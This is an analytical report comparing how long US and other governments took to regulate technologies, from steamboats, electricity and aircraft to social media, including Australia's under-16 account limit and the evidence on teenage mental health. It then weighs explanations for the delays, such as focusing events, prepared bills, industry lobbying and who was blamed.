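A 2015 Australian law let a commissioner order large social networks to take down bullying aimed at a child. In November 2024, parliament set a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, which took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, X and YouTube must take "reasonable steps" to keep younger children from holding accounts. The eSafety Commissioner enforces the limit, and a court can fine a company up to A$49.5 million. The "ban" on children regulates the platforms, and children and parents face no penalty.

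Platforms closed about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks of Australia's under-16 limit. University of Newcastle researchers surveyed 408 adolescents before the limit and three months after it, and found that more than 85 per cent of under-16s still used restricted platforms. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that 15 to 19 per cent used a fake account and 9 to 29 per cent used someone else's. Daily use rose among over-16s, whom the limit did not cover, and fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds. The law may therefore have had a small effect that the 85 per cent figure does not reflect, though a sample of 408 is too small to establish this.

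Two other surveys had similar results. The commissioner's own study found that more than eight in ten teenagers were still on social media after three months. It attributed this to weak age checks by the companies, and found that parents knew less about their children's habits than before, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026). In a survey of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15, which Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes, 57 had lost an account but 105 had kept or created one. The government defended the limit by comparing it to the minimum drinking age, as iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reported. The comparison has some force, since few people would repeal a drinking age because teenagers get round it. But these surveys measured use, so they can't show whether children's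 health improved.

By July 2026, more than 20 countries had adopted or proposed restrictions on children's use of social media, and five had them in force, according to an AFP count in Hürriyet Daily News' *Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children*. Brazil now requires platforms to link under-16s' accounts to a parent's. The United Arab Emirates announced a ban for under-15s in June (Tusing, 2026, *UAE bans social media for under-15s*). Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye were preparing their own laws.

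### American bills and American juries

The main federal proposal, the Kids Online Safety Act, would have required platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors from harms such as eating disorders and compulsive use. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it. In December 2025, a House subcommittee approved a version without that duty of care. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, requires platforms to remove sexual images published without the subject's consent, including AI fakes, within 48 hours of the subject's complaint. The Federal Trade Commission has enforced that requirement since May 2026.

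States began passing broader laws in 2022, and the industry group NetChoice sued to stop many of them. Federal judges blocked several on free speech grounds, including California's law on designing services for children.

A young woman in Los Angeles sued Meta and YouTube, arguing that they had designed their services to be addictive and had harmed her health when she was a child. Her lawyers got past Section 230 by challenging features such as endless scrolling rather than users' posts. A jury found both companies liable on 25 March 2026, a day after a New Mexico jury found against Meta in a case brought by the state, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the Los Angeles trial began.

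The $6 million award was trivial for Meta, but the trial was a test case for thousands of similar pending claims. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies then appealed (NewsRadio WFLA, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

The appeal matters because design and content are hard to separate. Endless scrolling would addict nobody if the posts were dull, so a claim about scrolling may be a claim about the posts. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta a terrible company but warns people against celebrating the verdicts.

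### Does social media harm teenagers' mental health?

The share of American high school girls who said they felt persistently sad or hopeless rose from 36 per cent in 2011 to 57 per cent in 2021. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones and social media. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, replies that the research does not support such a strong claim. The two sides often use the same data.

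Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed survey answers from more than 350,000 adolescents in thousands of ways and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being. Haidt, Jean Twenge and colleagues (2022) used the same kind of data but separated social media from other screens and girls from boys. They found a correlation of about 0.2 for girls, equivalent to 4 per cent of the variation. Both results can be right, since they measure different things. But because the surveys compare heavy and light users at one moment, neither study can show whether social media makes girls unhappy or unhappy girls use it more.

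Following the same people over time helps with that problem. Sarah Coyne and colleagues (2020) tracked 500 young people for eight years and found that those who increased their use did not become more depressed or anxious as a result. But Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed almost 12,000 American children from the age of nine or ten and found that a rise in a child's use preceded a small rise in depressive symptoms, while symptoms did not predict later use.

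The strongest evidence on whether social media harms mental health comes from Facebook's launch. Facebook opened to colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006, so Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) could compare students who had it with students who did not yet. Its arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. But these were college students using an early Facebook without an algorithmic feed or a phone app.

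In experiments, researchers pay or ask people to stop using social media. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks, and their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. Christopher Ferguson (2024) pooled 27 experiments and found a similar effect, 0.088, but could not distinguish it from zero. Haidt and Zach Rausch objected that some of these studies lasted a week or less, so withdrawal could have hidden a benefit. An experiment needs nearly 2,000 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.09 reliably, and many had a few hundred at most. The experiments also mostly studied adults. The effect of one person quitting alone is a poor guide to what happens when a whole school quits.

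The average effect of social media is probably harmful but small, and it is much less certain for teenagers than for adults. If 10 per cent of a group have serious symptoms and everyone shifts by 0.085 standard deviations, the share rises to about 11.6 per cent. Across tens of millions of teenagers, that would mean many more with serious symptoms, but it would explain only a small part of the rise among American girls.

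In 2023 two official bodies reached different conclusions from this evidence. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that it did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the population. The Surgeon General, the government's chief public health spokesman, said nobody could yet conclude that social media was sufficiently safe for children. They differed mainly over who should bear the burden of proof. The 1938 drug law required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, but no social media platform has ever had to do the same.

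Waiting for proof made it harder to get. The best comparison group existed between 2004 and 2006, while some colleges still lacked Facebook, but economists didn't publish their results from it until 2022. Once nearly every teenager had an account, researchers had hardly anyone to compare them with. Australia's limit might have created a new comparison group, but most children stayed online. The dispute excuses only part of the delay, because governments didn't need a study of depression to act on illegal threats, scams or sexual images of children.

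### The six dates

For the United States, the dates are as follows.

| Event | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | 2004 | Facebook's launch, though it was free to users and older networks existed |
| Mass use | 2008 | About a quarter of adults used a social network |
| First widely reported serious harm | 2007 | Press reports of Megan Meier's death the year before |
| First soft law | 2008 | MySpace's agreement with 49 attorneys general |
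| First user rule | 2008 | Missouri's law on electronic harassment |
| First maker rule | 2025 | Take It Down Act |

The United States took 21 years to regulate social media, counting from Facebook's launch in 2004. The lag was 18 years from the first serious harm and 17 from mass use. Counting from the same launch, Australia took 11 years, Germany 13, the EU as a whole 18 and Britain 19. These foreign figures are slightly too long because Facebook did not open to the general public until September 2006.

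The American end date could be much earlier or later, depending on which law counts. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 applied to Facebook from its launch and is why most networks set their minimum age at 13, but it governs children's data, not what networks show them. The Take It Down Act is also narrow. Congress still appears to have passed no general duty to protect minors on social media, and the lag for that duty had reached 22 years by December 2026.

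## Do steamboats, electricity and aircraft show the same pattern?

Steamboats carried American passengers for 31 years before Congress set safety rules for them, so their history resembles that of the car. Electricity and aircraft fit the pattern less well, because power companies and aircraft makers had to follow safety rules decades before a quarter of Americans had electricity at home or had ever flown.

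### The first steamboat law

Robert Fulton began commercial steamboat service on the Hudson River in 1807. *Blood and Steam* (White, 2019) describes how towns along the Mississippi came to depend on steamboats for trade by about 1830. These boats ran on high-pressure steam, and a boiler failure could tear one apart. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that explosions killed 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848.

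The steamboat Aetna exploded in New York Harbor in 1824, killing 13 people. The publicity led the US House to discuss a bill banning high-pressure engines, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, but the bill died. After an explosion on the Helen McGregor killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the House asked the Treasury to investigate. The Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a society for applied science in Philadelphia, to run experiments. Historians consider this the first federal research grant.

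The Institute's team blew up test boilers in a quarry. It disproved a popular theory that water inside a boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen then exploded. It also recommended better gauges and better iron. But the Institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and few of the people who ran the boats knew about it. A bill of 1832 had also failed. New York and Louisiana had passed their own laws "long before" Congress acted, according to an 1840 report to the U.S. Congress.

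On 25 April 1838 all four boilers of the steamboat Moselle exploded as it left Cincinnati. The captain was trying to protect the boat's reputation as the fastest on the river. White counts 81 deaths, while Langlois and colleagues give 151. President Martin Van Buren signed the first steamboat act on 7 July, ten weeks later. The Senate already had a draft on 9 January, according to Brockmann's *Introduction*, and passed its bill before the explosion. The disaster persuaded the House to follow.

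### Why the 1838 Act failed

The Act relied on inspectors to make sure that boilers were safe, but it gave them almost no instructions. It didn't define "safe" or list any tests. Federal district judges appointed the inspectors, and few judges knew anything about steamboats. The U.S. Congress also barred anyone with an interest in making engines or boilers from serving as inspectors, which prevented a conflict of interest but excluded many of the people who understood the machinery.

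Inspectors' only income from the job was the $5 that boat owners paid them for each inspection. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, reports that some collected their fees without going to the wharves. They also ignored the most useful test, the hydrostatic test, in which an inspector pumps water into a boiler at more than its normal pressure. A weak boiler then leaks harmlessly instead of exploding.

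Congress also tried to deter negligence through the courts. An explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, and crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages. Steamboat engineers resented a law that threatened them with prison but let untrained men take their jobs, so they formed associations and lobbied for examinations and licences. *A Bill To amend an act*, introduced in Congress in 1844, would have set qualifications for engineers on high-pressure boats. The second steamboat act, in 1852, was the first to require engineers to have a federal licence.

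### The 1852 Act and the Henry Clay

On 28 July 1852 the Henry Clay caught fire on the Hudson after racing another steamboat. The Henry Clay was carrying about 500 passengers and had two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died. The second steamboat act became law 33 days later, on 30 August, so it looks like a hurried reaction.

The bill was already before Congress when the Henry Clay burned. Bernhardt found that Congress began redrafting the law in 1850, and that a steamboat captain wrote to Senator John Davis about "this Bill of yours" in May 1852. White dates the start of Congress's work to late 1852. That must be wrong, because the House passed the bill by 147 votes to 27 on 25 August (Voteview, *32nd Congress > House > Vote 303*). The fire may have hurried the last votes, but it cannot be the reason Congress wrote the law.

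Boiler explosions had also kept up the pressure for regulation. *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports that seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the Act passed. That figure seems too high, because the tables in Langlois and colleagues imply 238 deaths in all of 1852 on the western rivers, where most accidents happened.

The new Act was much more specific:

- Inspectors had to give each boiler a hydrostatic test every year, at one and a half times its working pressure, which could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch.
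- Manufacturers had to stamp boiler plates to show their quality.
- Engineers and pilots needed a licence.
- Inspectors received salaries, and nine supervising inspectors with technical knowledge oversaw them.

Many western boats had been running at 200 pounds per square inch or more. Owners in Louisville claimed that under the new limit the trip from New Orleans would take a month. Engineers had wanted the law but rebelled against one part of it, the "safety guard" that the Treasury made boats install. This device contained an alloy that melted when the boiler overheated, which warned the engineer. The engineers considered it unreliable and an insult to their skill. Some sabotaged it, and it had disappeared by the early 1860s.

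### Did the steamboat laws reduce explosions?

Langlois and colleagues estimated how far passengers and crews travelled on the western rivers each year, so we can compare the danger before and after each Act. The totals below come from multiplying out their annual rates.

| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion miles travelled | Deaths per billion miles travelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
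| 1834–38 | 53 | 634 | 23 | 273 |
| 1839–43 | 39 | 316 | 10 | 81 |
| 1847–51 | 68 | 817 | 9 | 105 |
| 1853–57 | 29 | 232 | 2 | 19 |

Explosions per mile fell by more than half after the 1838 Act and by almost three-quarters after the 1852 Act. But steamboats had been getting safer since the 1820s as engineers improved the machinery. When Langlois and colleagues allowed for that trend, they found no effect from the 1838 Act and a large one from the 1852 Act. Their projection implies about 130 explosions between 1853 and 1860 without the 1852 Act, compared with the 47 that occurred. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) credits both Acts with making steamboats safer, but the 1838 inspections seem unlikely to have helped because so many inspectors barely carried them out.

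Some of the drop after 1852 may have had other causes. Just before the Act, many boats got a new pump that kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat was docked, when most explosions happened. By 1860 the gap between the projected and actual rates had also narrowed a good deal.

White counts 28 explosions in both 1847–51 and 1853–57, and concludes that the law made little difference at first. This nearly matches the count by Langlois and colleagues for the later period but differs greatly for the earlier one. Langlois and colleagues' count is more reliable because their list supplemented newspaper and government reports with shipping directories, so it probably missed fewer explosions.

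### The Sultana and the 1871 Act

On 27 April 1865 the steamboat Sultana exploded near Memphis with more than 2,000 people aboard, mostly Union soldiers released from Confederate prisons. One common estimate is 1,700 deaths. The boat's certificate allowed fewer than 400 people. The captain had ordered a quick patch on a leaking boiler to avoid losing the contract to carry the troops. When he later objected to the crowding, army officers claimed military necessity.

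Existing law therefore already covered much of what went wrong, but nobody enforced it. Local boards of inspectors had little money to pursue offenders, and no Treasury official was responsible only for steamboats. On 28 February 1871, almost six years after the explosion, Congress passed a third act. It provided for a Supervising Inspector-General to run a national Steamboat Inspection Service and let inspectors limit the number of passengers. The figures in Langlois and colleagues stop at 1860, so they cannot show whether this act worked.

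### Electricity

A company in San Francisco began selling electric light to customers in 1879. Poor wiring started fires, and insurers had to pay for the damage. In 1881 the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurance companies, published rules for electric lighting. No court could enforce such rules, but insurers charged less for buildings that followed them. The Society of Telegraph Engineers and of Electricians published British wiring rules in 1882.

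The United States soon had several competing electrical codes, which engineers, insurers and manufacturers merged into the National Electrical Code of 1897. Underwriters Laboratories, which tested equipment for the insurers, published its first list of approved devices in 1898.

Cities and states later wrote the National Electrical Code into their own laws, making it binding on builders and electricians. From 1913 the National Bureau of Standards, a federal agency, drafted a separate safety code for power lines and generating stations, which state regulators could adopt. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted the National Electrical Code for workplaces in 1971.

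New York State acted before the engineers had finished. In 1884 it ordered companies to bury the telegraph, telephone and electric wires that hung over its largest cities, and in 1885 it created a commission to enforce the order. The companies mostly ignored the law. In October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died in the wires above a Manhattan street in front of a crowd, and the city began cutting lines down. The companies got a court order to stop the cutting but later lost. Much of the city went back to gas lamps and candles that winter.

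Some of the demands for regulation came from competitors. Thomas Edison, whose company sold direct current, used the deaths to call for a ban on the alternating current that rival companies sold. He also argued against burying the wires, which would have been more useful than a ban.

Britain regulated power companies about a year after its first public electricity supply. The Electric Lighting Act of 1882 let the government attach safety conditions when it authorised a company to supply electricity.

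### Aircraft

The Wright brothers first flew in December 1903. In September 1908 Orville Wright crashed during an army trial in Virginia, killing his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, the first person to die in an aeroplane crash. American makers sold their first aeroplanes in 1909. In 1911 Connecticut required pilots to have licences, and the Aero Club of America began issuing voluntary ones.

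Britain set rules for civil aircraft before airlines had really begun. Temporary regulations in 1919 required pilots to hold licences and passenger aircraft to have certificates showing they were fit to fly. The Air Navigation Act 1920 then put an international agreement, the Paris Convention, into British law. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it.

After the First World War, the American army sold off surplus aircraft cheaply. Pilots known as barnstormers flew them from town to town, performing stunts and selling rides. No federal official checked the aircraft or the pilots, and newspapers were eager to report their crashes.

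Companies that wanted to run regular air services asked Congress for rules. Crashes by barnstormers frightened away the companies' customers, because the public could not easily tell a careful operator from a reckless one. A government certificate would help passengers, investors and insurers tell them apart. Aircraft also crossed state lines, so a single federal system was simpler than a different law in every state. The companies also wanted the government to pay for navigation lights along the routes. Herbert Hoover, then the commerce secretary, said that no other industry was asking for regulation.

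Some opponents of federal aviation regulation distrusted federal power and wanted to leave aviation to the states. In 1925 President Calvin Coolidge appointed a board, which recommended federal regulation, and the Air Commerce Act became law on 20 May 1926. It put the Commerce Department in charge of licensing pilots, certifying aircraft, setting traffic rules and investigating accidents. American airlines carried only about 6,000 passengers that year.

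### Seven technologies compared

The dates and lags below are for the United States, and the lags are in years.

| | Steamboats | Electricity | Medicines | Cars | Aircraft | Internet | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sale | 1807 | 1879 | before 1776 | about 1896 | 1909 | 1989 | 2004 |
| Mass use | about 1830 | about 1917 | by late 1800s | about 1920 | after 1950 | 1998 | 2008 |
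| First serious harm | 1824 | 1881 | 1901 | 1899 | 1908 | 1988 | 2007 |
| First soft law | 1836 | 1881 | 1820 | mid-1920s | 1911 | 1989 | 2008 |
| First user rule | 1838 | early 1900s | 1914 | 1901 | 1911 | 1986 | 2008 |
| First maker rule | 1838 | 1885 | 1902 | 1966 | 1926 | 1998 | 2025 |
| **Lag from first sale** | 31 | 6 | over 125 | 70 | 17 | 9 | 21 |
| **Lag from mass use** | 8 | rule came 32 years earlier | unknown | 46 | rule came over 24 years earlier | 0 | 17 |
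| **Lag from first serious harm** | 14 | 4 | under 1 | 67 | 18 | 10 | 18 |

Some of the new dates are debatable. Steamboat explosions had killed people since at least 1816, but the explosion on the Aetna was the first to lead to a bill in the House. The 1881 harm from electricity was the death of a man in Buffalo who touched a generator. The user rules for steamboats are the criminal penalties for crews, since passengers did not operate the boats.

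In all seven cases, the first rule for makers came after the first serious harm and the first soft law. Governments wrote rules for users before rules for makers with cars, aircraft, the internet and social media, but not with steamboats, electricity or medicines. Widespread use clearly came before rules for makers with steamboats, cars and social media, and probably with medicines, but after them with electricity and aircraft.

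The length of a lag can depend heavily on which rule is counted. The first federal steamboat law came 31 years after the first sale, the first one that clearly worked came after 45 years, and the central inspection service came after 64. Counting early state laws would shorten the steamboat lag. The lag for electricity is six years because New York State acted early, but it would be at least 92 years if only federal rules counted, as they do for cars.

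So an average of these lags would mean little. Leaving out medicines, which were sold before the country existed, the average lag from first sale is about 26 years. It falls to 17 without cars, and rises to 40 with the federal date for electricity.

Whether governments seem to be getting faster or slower at regulating new technologies depends on which technologies are compared. The lag averages 31 years for steamboats, electricity, cars and aircraft, and 15 years for the internet and social media. This suggests that governments have become twice as fast, although people often say they are falling further behind. But without cars, the earlier average drops to 18 years and most of the improvement disappears. Comparing only the internet with social media would suggest that governments have become slower.

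More cases would help only if somebody chose them differently. Historians remember these seven because they changed daily life and because people died or suffered before governments regulated them. Estimating how often regulation comes late would require a list of all new technologies from some period, however their regulation turned out, including the many that never needed special rules.

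## What determined how long it took?

Governments acted sooner when people could trace a harm to a company's product and blamed the company for it. This explanation fits the seven histories better than the more common one, that laws follow disasters. A disaster can help explain why a law passed in a particular year, but it explains little about the decades before.

Six factors might explain how long regulation took: whether the harm was sudden and traceable, whether a single event drew attention to it, whether a bill was ready, what the industry wanted, whether an agency already had staff and legal power, and who took the blame. Seven technologies are too few to separate the effects of six factors statistically, and several of the factors tend to occur together. Almost all of them favored delay for American cars before the 1960s, so the 67 years between the first death and the first rule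 for manufacturers cannot show which factor mattered most.

### Sudden harm and scattered harm

On 18 June 1947 President Truman told his second Highway Safety Conference that road accidents had killed 33,500 people the year before. If they had all died at once in one community, he said, "the whole world would have been profoundly shocked" and the country would have used every resource to stop it happening again (Truman Library, 1947).

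Seven weeks earlier, in *Remarks to a Special Group on the Role of the Press*, Truman (1947) had told newspaper managers that in 1946 a railway wreck in Illinois killed 47 people, a handful of hotel fires killed about 250, and a series of air crashes around the world killed another 250. These disasters made headlines everywhere. American roads killed as many people every six days as all of them combined, but each road crash was local news.

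Presidents Truman and Eisenhower tried to make road deaths look like a single event by comparing them to a war, but neither comparison led to a rule for carmakers. Truman used the Normandy campaign. According to the Federal Highway Administration, Eisenhower told business leaders in 1953 that he was tired of roads killing three to four times as many people a year as the Korean War.

Truman was right that scattered deaths get less attention, but governments could still act on them when investigators traced the injuries to one product. The victims of Elixir Sulfanilamide lived in many places and fell ill over several weeks, and thalidomide harmed children in many countries over about four years. A car crash is harder to trace to one cause because it may involve the driver, the road, the weather and the vehicle. In 1947 few people would have thought to blame the steering column.

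Social media fits this explanation well. Germany and the United States first regulated criminal posts and intimate images, which are easy to trace, and Congress still has no law on social media's gradual effects on mental health.

Steamboats seem to be an exception to the pattern of sudden, visible harm leading to faster regulation, because Congress took 14 years to act after the Aetna's boiler exploded. The delay may be partly because engineers disagreed about why boilers burst until the Franklin Institute published its experiments in 1836, two years before the first Act. But Congress made little use of the findings, so the timing may be a coincidence. Aircraft are a clearer exception, because everyone could see a crash and federal rules still took 18 years.

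### Focusing events

A focusing event is a sudden, visible disaster that puts a problem on the political agenda. The political scientist Thomas Birkland developed the idea in *After Disaster* (1997). He defines a focusing event as a rare event that does harm or reveals a danger of worse harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and officials at about the same time.

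Birkland compared how Congress responded to hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Earthquakes led to more discussion of prevention than hurricanes did, because seismologists and engineers were organised and ready to use each earthquake to press for better policy. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, so Congress mostly talked about relief. On this account, a disaster's effect depends on who is prepared to use it to press for change.

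Laws followed within a year of the St. Louis antitoxin deaths and the explosion of the Moselle, but several other laws were not responses to a disaster. Airlines and aircraft makers asked for the 1926 Act, Congress passed the children's privacy law of 1998 without any deaths to prompt it, and New York ordered electric companies to bury their wires five years before John Feeks died in them. A scandal about private detectives helped the car safety law pass.

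The size of a disaster also doesn't reliably predict how quickly governments respond. Congress acted less than a year after thirteen children died in St. Louis, but took almost six years to pass the next steamboat act after the Sultana disaster killed about 1,700 people. Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, lists factors besides the scale of the harm that affect the response, including whether there are clear villains and victims and whether people think the same thing could happen to them. The last of these may help explain the slow response to the Sultana, since few Americans could expect to be a released prisoner on an army transport.

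In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), the political scientists Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin studied the 1938 drug law because scholars so often use it as an example of a tragedy that led to regulation. They complain that scholars repeat the link between tragedy and regulation so readily that hardly anyone has examined it. The fact that a law followed a disaster does not show how the disaster produced the law. Carpenter and Sin worked from the records of the FDA, the American Medical Association and the congressional committees, and from Senator Copeland's papers.

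Press coverage makes it doubtful that public anger, the usual explanation for new regulation, forced Congress to pass the 1938 drug law. Cavers found that in five years the *New York Times* had put the bill on its front page only once, because of a disturbance in the Senate gallery. According to Ballentine, Congress had settled most of the arguments by 1937, but the bill had stalled. The deaths probably did more to move a few legislators who already knew the bill than to rouse voters.

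### A bill ready to pass

Public attention fades faster than most legislatures can write a law. Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, counted *New York Times* articles after five environmental disasters and found that coverage returned to normal within a couple of years. Reformers who start drafting a bill after a disaster may finish too late to benefit from that attention, so it helps to have one ready. Balleisen's list of what separates real change from cosmetic change begins with how much a government had already invested in reforms that others had blocked.

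Most of the American laws in these histories had a long preparation behind them.

| Law | Work before the event | Event | Time from event to law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, 1838 | A bill failed in 1832; the Senate had a new draft by January 1838 | Moselle explosion | 10 weeks |
| Steamboats, 1852 | Congress began a redraft in 1850 | Henry Clay fire | 33 days |
| Vaccines and antitoxins, 1902 | Apparently none | St. Louis deaths | Under a year |
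| Food and drugs, 1906 | More than 100 bills in 25 years | Magazine articles on patent medicines | About 9 months |
| Drugs, 1938 | A bill before Congress from 1933 | Elixir Sulfanilamide | Under 9 months |
| Drugs, 1962 | Several years of Senate hearings | Thalidomide | 11 months |
| Cars, 1966 | Senate hearings from March 1965 | General Motors admits investigating Nader | 6 months |

The 1902 law is the exception. Congress passed it quickly without an earlier bill, perhaps because it was short and affected only a few manufacturers. Where no bill existed and the subject was more complicated, disasters led to less action. For example, the explosion of the steamboat Helen McGregor in 1830 led to a research grant rather than a law.

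A bill that was already written may not address the disaster that gets it passed. The main new rule in the 1962 drug law, that companies must prove a drug works, had little to do with thalidomide.

The table includes only bills that passed, so it makes having a draft look more useful than it is. The House discussed a bill after the Aetna explosion in 1824, but it did not pass. Having a bill ready also explains only the last few months of a delay. Congress had food and drug bills for 25 years before 1906, and the companies were the main reason it did not pass them.

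### What the industry wanted

An industry can speed up a law by asking for it or delay it by lobbying against it. Airlines asked for federal certificates to win passengers' trust, while carmakers opposed a law until 1966, when they saw that one was coming.

Companies often want rules that hurt their competitors, and the competitors object. This happened repeatedly before the 1906 Act. Makers of baking powder from cream of tartar wanted rules that would disadvantage cheaper powder made from alum. Distillers of straight whiskey wanted blended whiskey to carry a label listing its contents, and the blenders organised to stop them. In 1892 the Senate passed a pure food bill that hog farmers supported because rivals were mixing lard with cottonseed oil, but cottonseed producers blocked it in the House. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) gives these examples and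 concludes that many producers wanted a law but could not agree on one.

Law and Libecap then tested what ended the stalemate by comparing two Senate votes on very similar bills. On 3 March 1903, 32 per cent of voting senators supported taking up a food and drug bill. On 21 February 1906, 71 per cent voted for the bill that became the Food and Drugs Act. For each vote, the economists estimated how a senator's choice depended on party, ideology, and the industries and reform groups in the senator's state.

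In 1903, senators from states with large patent medicine companies or blended whiskey distillers were significantly less likely to vote yes. The strength of the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which wanted patent medicines regulated because they contained alcohol, had no significant effect. By 1906, the temperance union's strength had a significant effect, and the medicine and blended whiskey interests no longer did.

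In October 1905, between the two votes, the magazine *Collier's* began running Samuel Hopkins Adams's articles on the alcohol and opiates in patent medicines. Law and Libecap conclude that such journalism made it politically damaging for senators to keep siding with the companies.

The design has two weaknesses. The 1903 vote was about procedure, so some senators may have voted no because they disliked the timing. The comparison also can't separate the effect of journalism from other changes over those three years, including President Theodore Roosevelt's growing support for the bill. Law and Libecap also credit Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, but it came out as a book a few days after the Senate vote. It had already run as a serial in a socialist weekly, but its main effect must have been on the House, which voted that summer. The articles in *Collier's* remain a plausible cause.

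By the 1930s the drug industry was united against the main reform bill, but it did not want to defeat every bill. Companies depended on customers' goodwill, and Cavers thought they feared that if they killed the bill, customers might conclude that their products could not survive regulation, and reformers would return with another bill. So the companies worked to narrow the bill, which took five years. They had plenty of help in the House, because every member had food, drug or cosmetic firms in his district.

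Industry opposition therefore explains a delay of some years quite well. It explains longer delays less well, because for most of the period before 1966 nobody in Congress seriously proposed a rule that carmakers needed to fight.

### Agencies with staff and legal power

An agency that already has legal power over an industry can write a new rule without waiting for a legislature, as the SEC did after the flash crash. When a new statute is necessary, the legislature can amend the law that gives the agency its powers, an advantage the United States had over West Germany after thalidomide.

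Agencies also campaign for new laws. Harvey Wiley, the head of the Bureau of Chemistry, which later became the FDA, spent years building support for the 1906 Act. He fed preservatives to volunteers from the Agriculture Department, whom the public called the "poison squad", and reported the effects. He spoke at women's clubs, and his staff gave reformers chemical analyses of patent medicines. In 1933 FDA officials and government lawyers did most of the work on the new drug bill, which they wrote in under three months with three outside advisers, including Cavers. Before 1966 the federal government had no comparable group of officials working on car design.

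A law may do very little if no agency is responsible for enforcing it. Law and Libecap report that nearly every state passed a pure food law between 1880 and 1900, but only half assigned enforcement to a particular agency, and the other laws were mostly for show.

But rivalry between agencies can also delay regulation. Some state food regulators opposed a federal law before 1906 because it might make them redundant. In 1936 the drug bill failed because supporters of the FDA and of the Federal Trade Commission each wanted their agency to control advertising. Representative Sam Rayburn told the House that in his 23 years there nobody had lobbied harder on any bill than the members of the Commission. Cavers thought many leading advertisers by then preferred the FDA, so this part of the delay came more from the government than from the companies.

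The seven first maker rules give this explanation mixed support. New York regulated electric wires quickly and only later set up a commission to enforce the order. Federal aviation rules came 40 years before federal car safety rules, though neither industry had a safety agency beforehand. The Federal Trade Commission predates social media, but it had no general power over how platforms treat their users. An existing agency seems to speed up the second law on a subject much more than the first.

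### Who took the blame

If people blame users for a harm, they ask for rules that bind users, and rules for makers can wait. With cars this lasted for most of the twentieth century, as people blamed drivers, state governments and roads before vehicle design. Truman asked newspapers to show readers how simple it was to prevent deaths "by merely practicing common sense safety". While preparing a 1954 speech on highways, Eisenhower listed the annual death toll first among the harms of an obsolete road network (Weingroff, 2003).

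The same thing happened in computer security after the Morris worm, when prosecutors charged its author and Congress did not regulate software companies. After Megan Meier's death, Missouri made online harassment a crime 17 years before Congress imposed a duty on social media platforms.

The first federal rule on medicines, by contrast, covered the producers, because nobody could reasonably blame a child for dying of a contaminated injection. Patients who took useless remedies had less protection, and it took Congress until 1962 to make companies prove that their products worked.

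Blaming users does not always delay rules for makers. The 1838 steamboat Act threatened negligent crews with prison and also required inspections of the owners' boilers. The 1926 aviation Act addressed reckless flying by licensing pilots, and it also required aircraft to be certified. Steamboats and aircraft were expensive and few, so inspecting each one was practical. Inspecting cars individually would have been much harder, because Americans had about 8 million of them by 1920.

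Blame is hard to treat as a separate cause of delay because it is partly a result of what the industry does. Carmakers supported driver safety campaigns for decades, which helped keep attention on drivers. People may also have blamed drivers because drivers do cause many crashes. The histories do not show how much each contributed to the delay.

### The disasters that led to no law

Historians usually start with a law and look backwards for its cause, and they nearly always find a disaster. Langlois and colleagues counted 53 boiler explosions on the western rivers between 1834 and 1838, or about one every five weeks. Any steamboat law passed in those years would probably have followed an explosion within a month or two. The Moselle explosion was one of the worst, and the House acted soon afterwards, so it probably mattered. But most of the other explosions led to no action, and histories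 of regulation rarely mention them.

Researchers who study only disasters that led to laws will overestimate how much disasters influence regulation, which is a form of selection bias. The best-known recent collection of cases, on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan, has this limit by design. In its concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) explain that they chose cases in which some change had followed because they wanted to know how regulation changes after a crisis, not whether it does. They name possible cases where little changed, including American mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy, and a major law with no crisis before it, the 1990 programme to reduce acid rain.

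Kahn's study comes closer to testing whether disasters produce laws. It covers the toxic waste dump at Love Canal in New York State, the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the gas leak at Bhopal in India, and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Kahn identified 15 US House votes on measures connected with these events and compared them with other environmental votes in the same years, from a list of 380 between 1973 and 2002. On average, members were less likely to take the environmental side on votes that followed a disaster. Liberal members from the Northeast were the most likely to move toward the environmental side.

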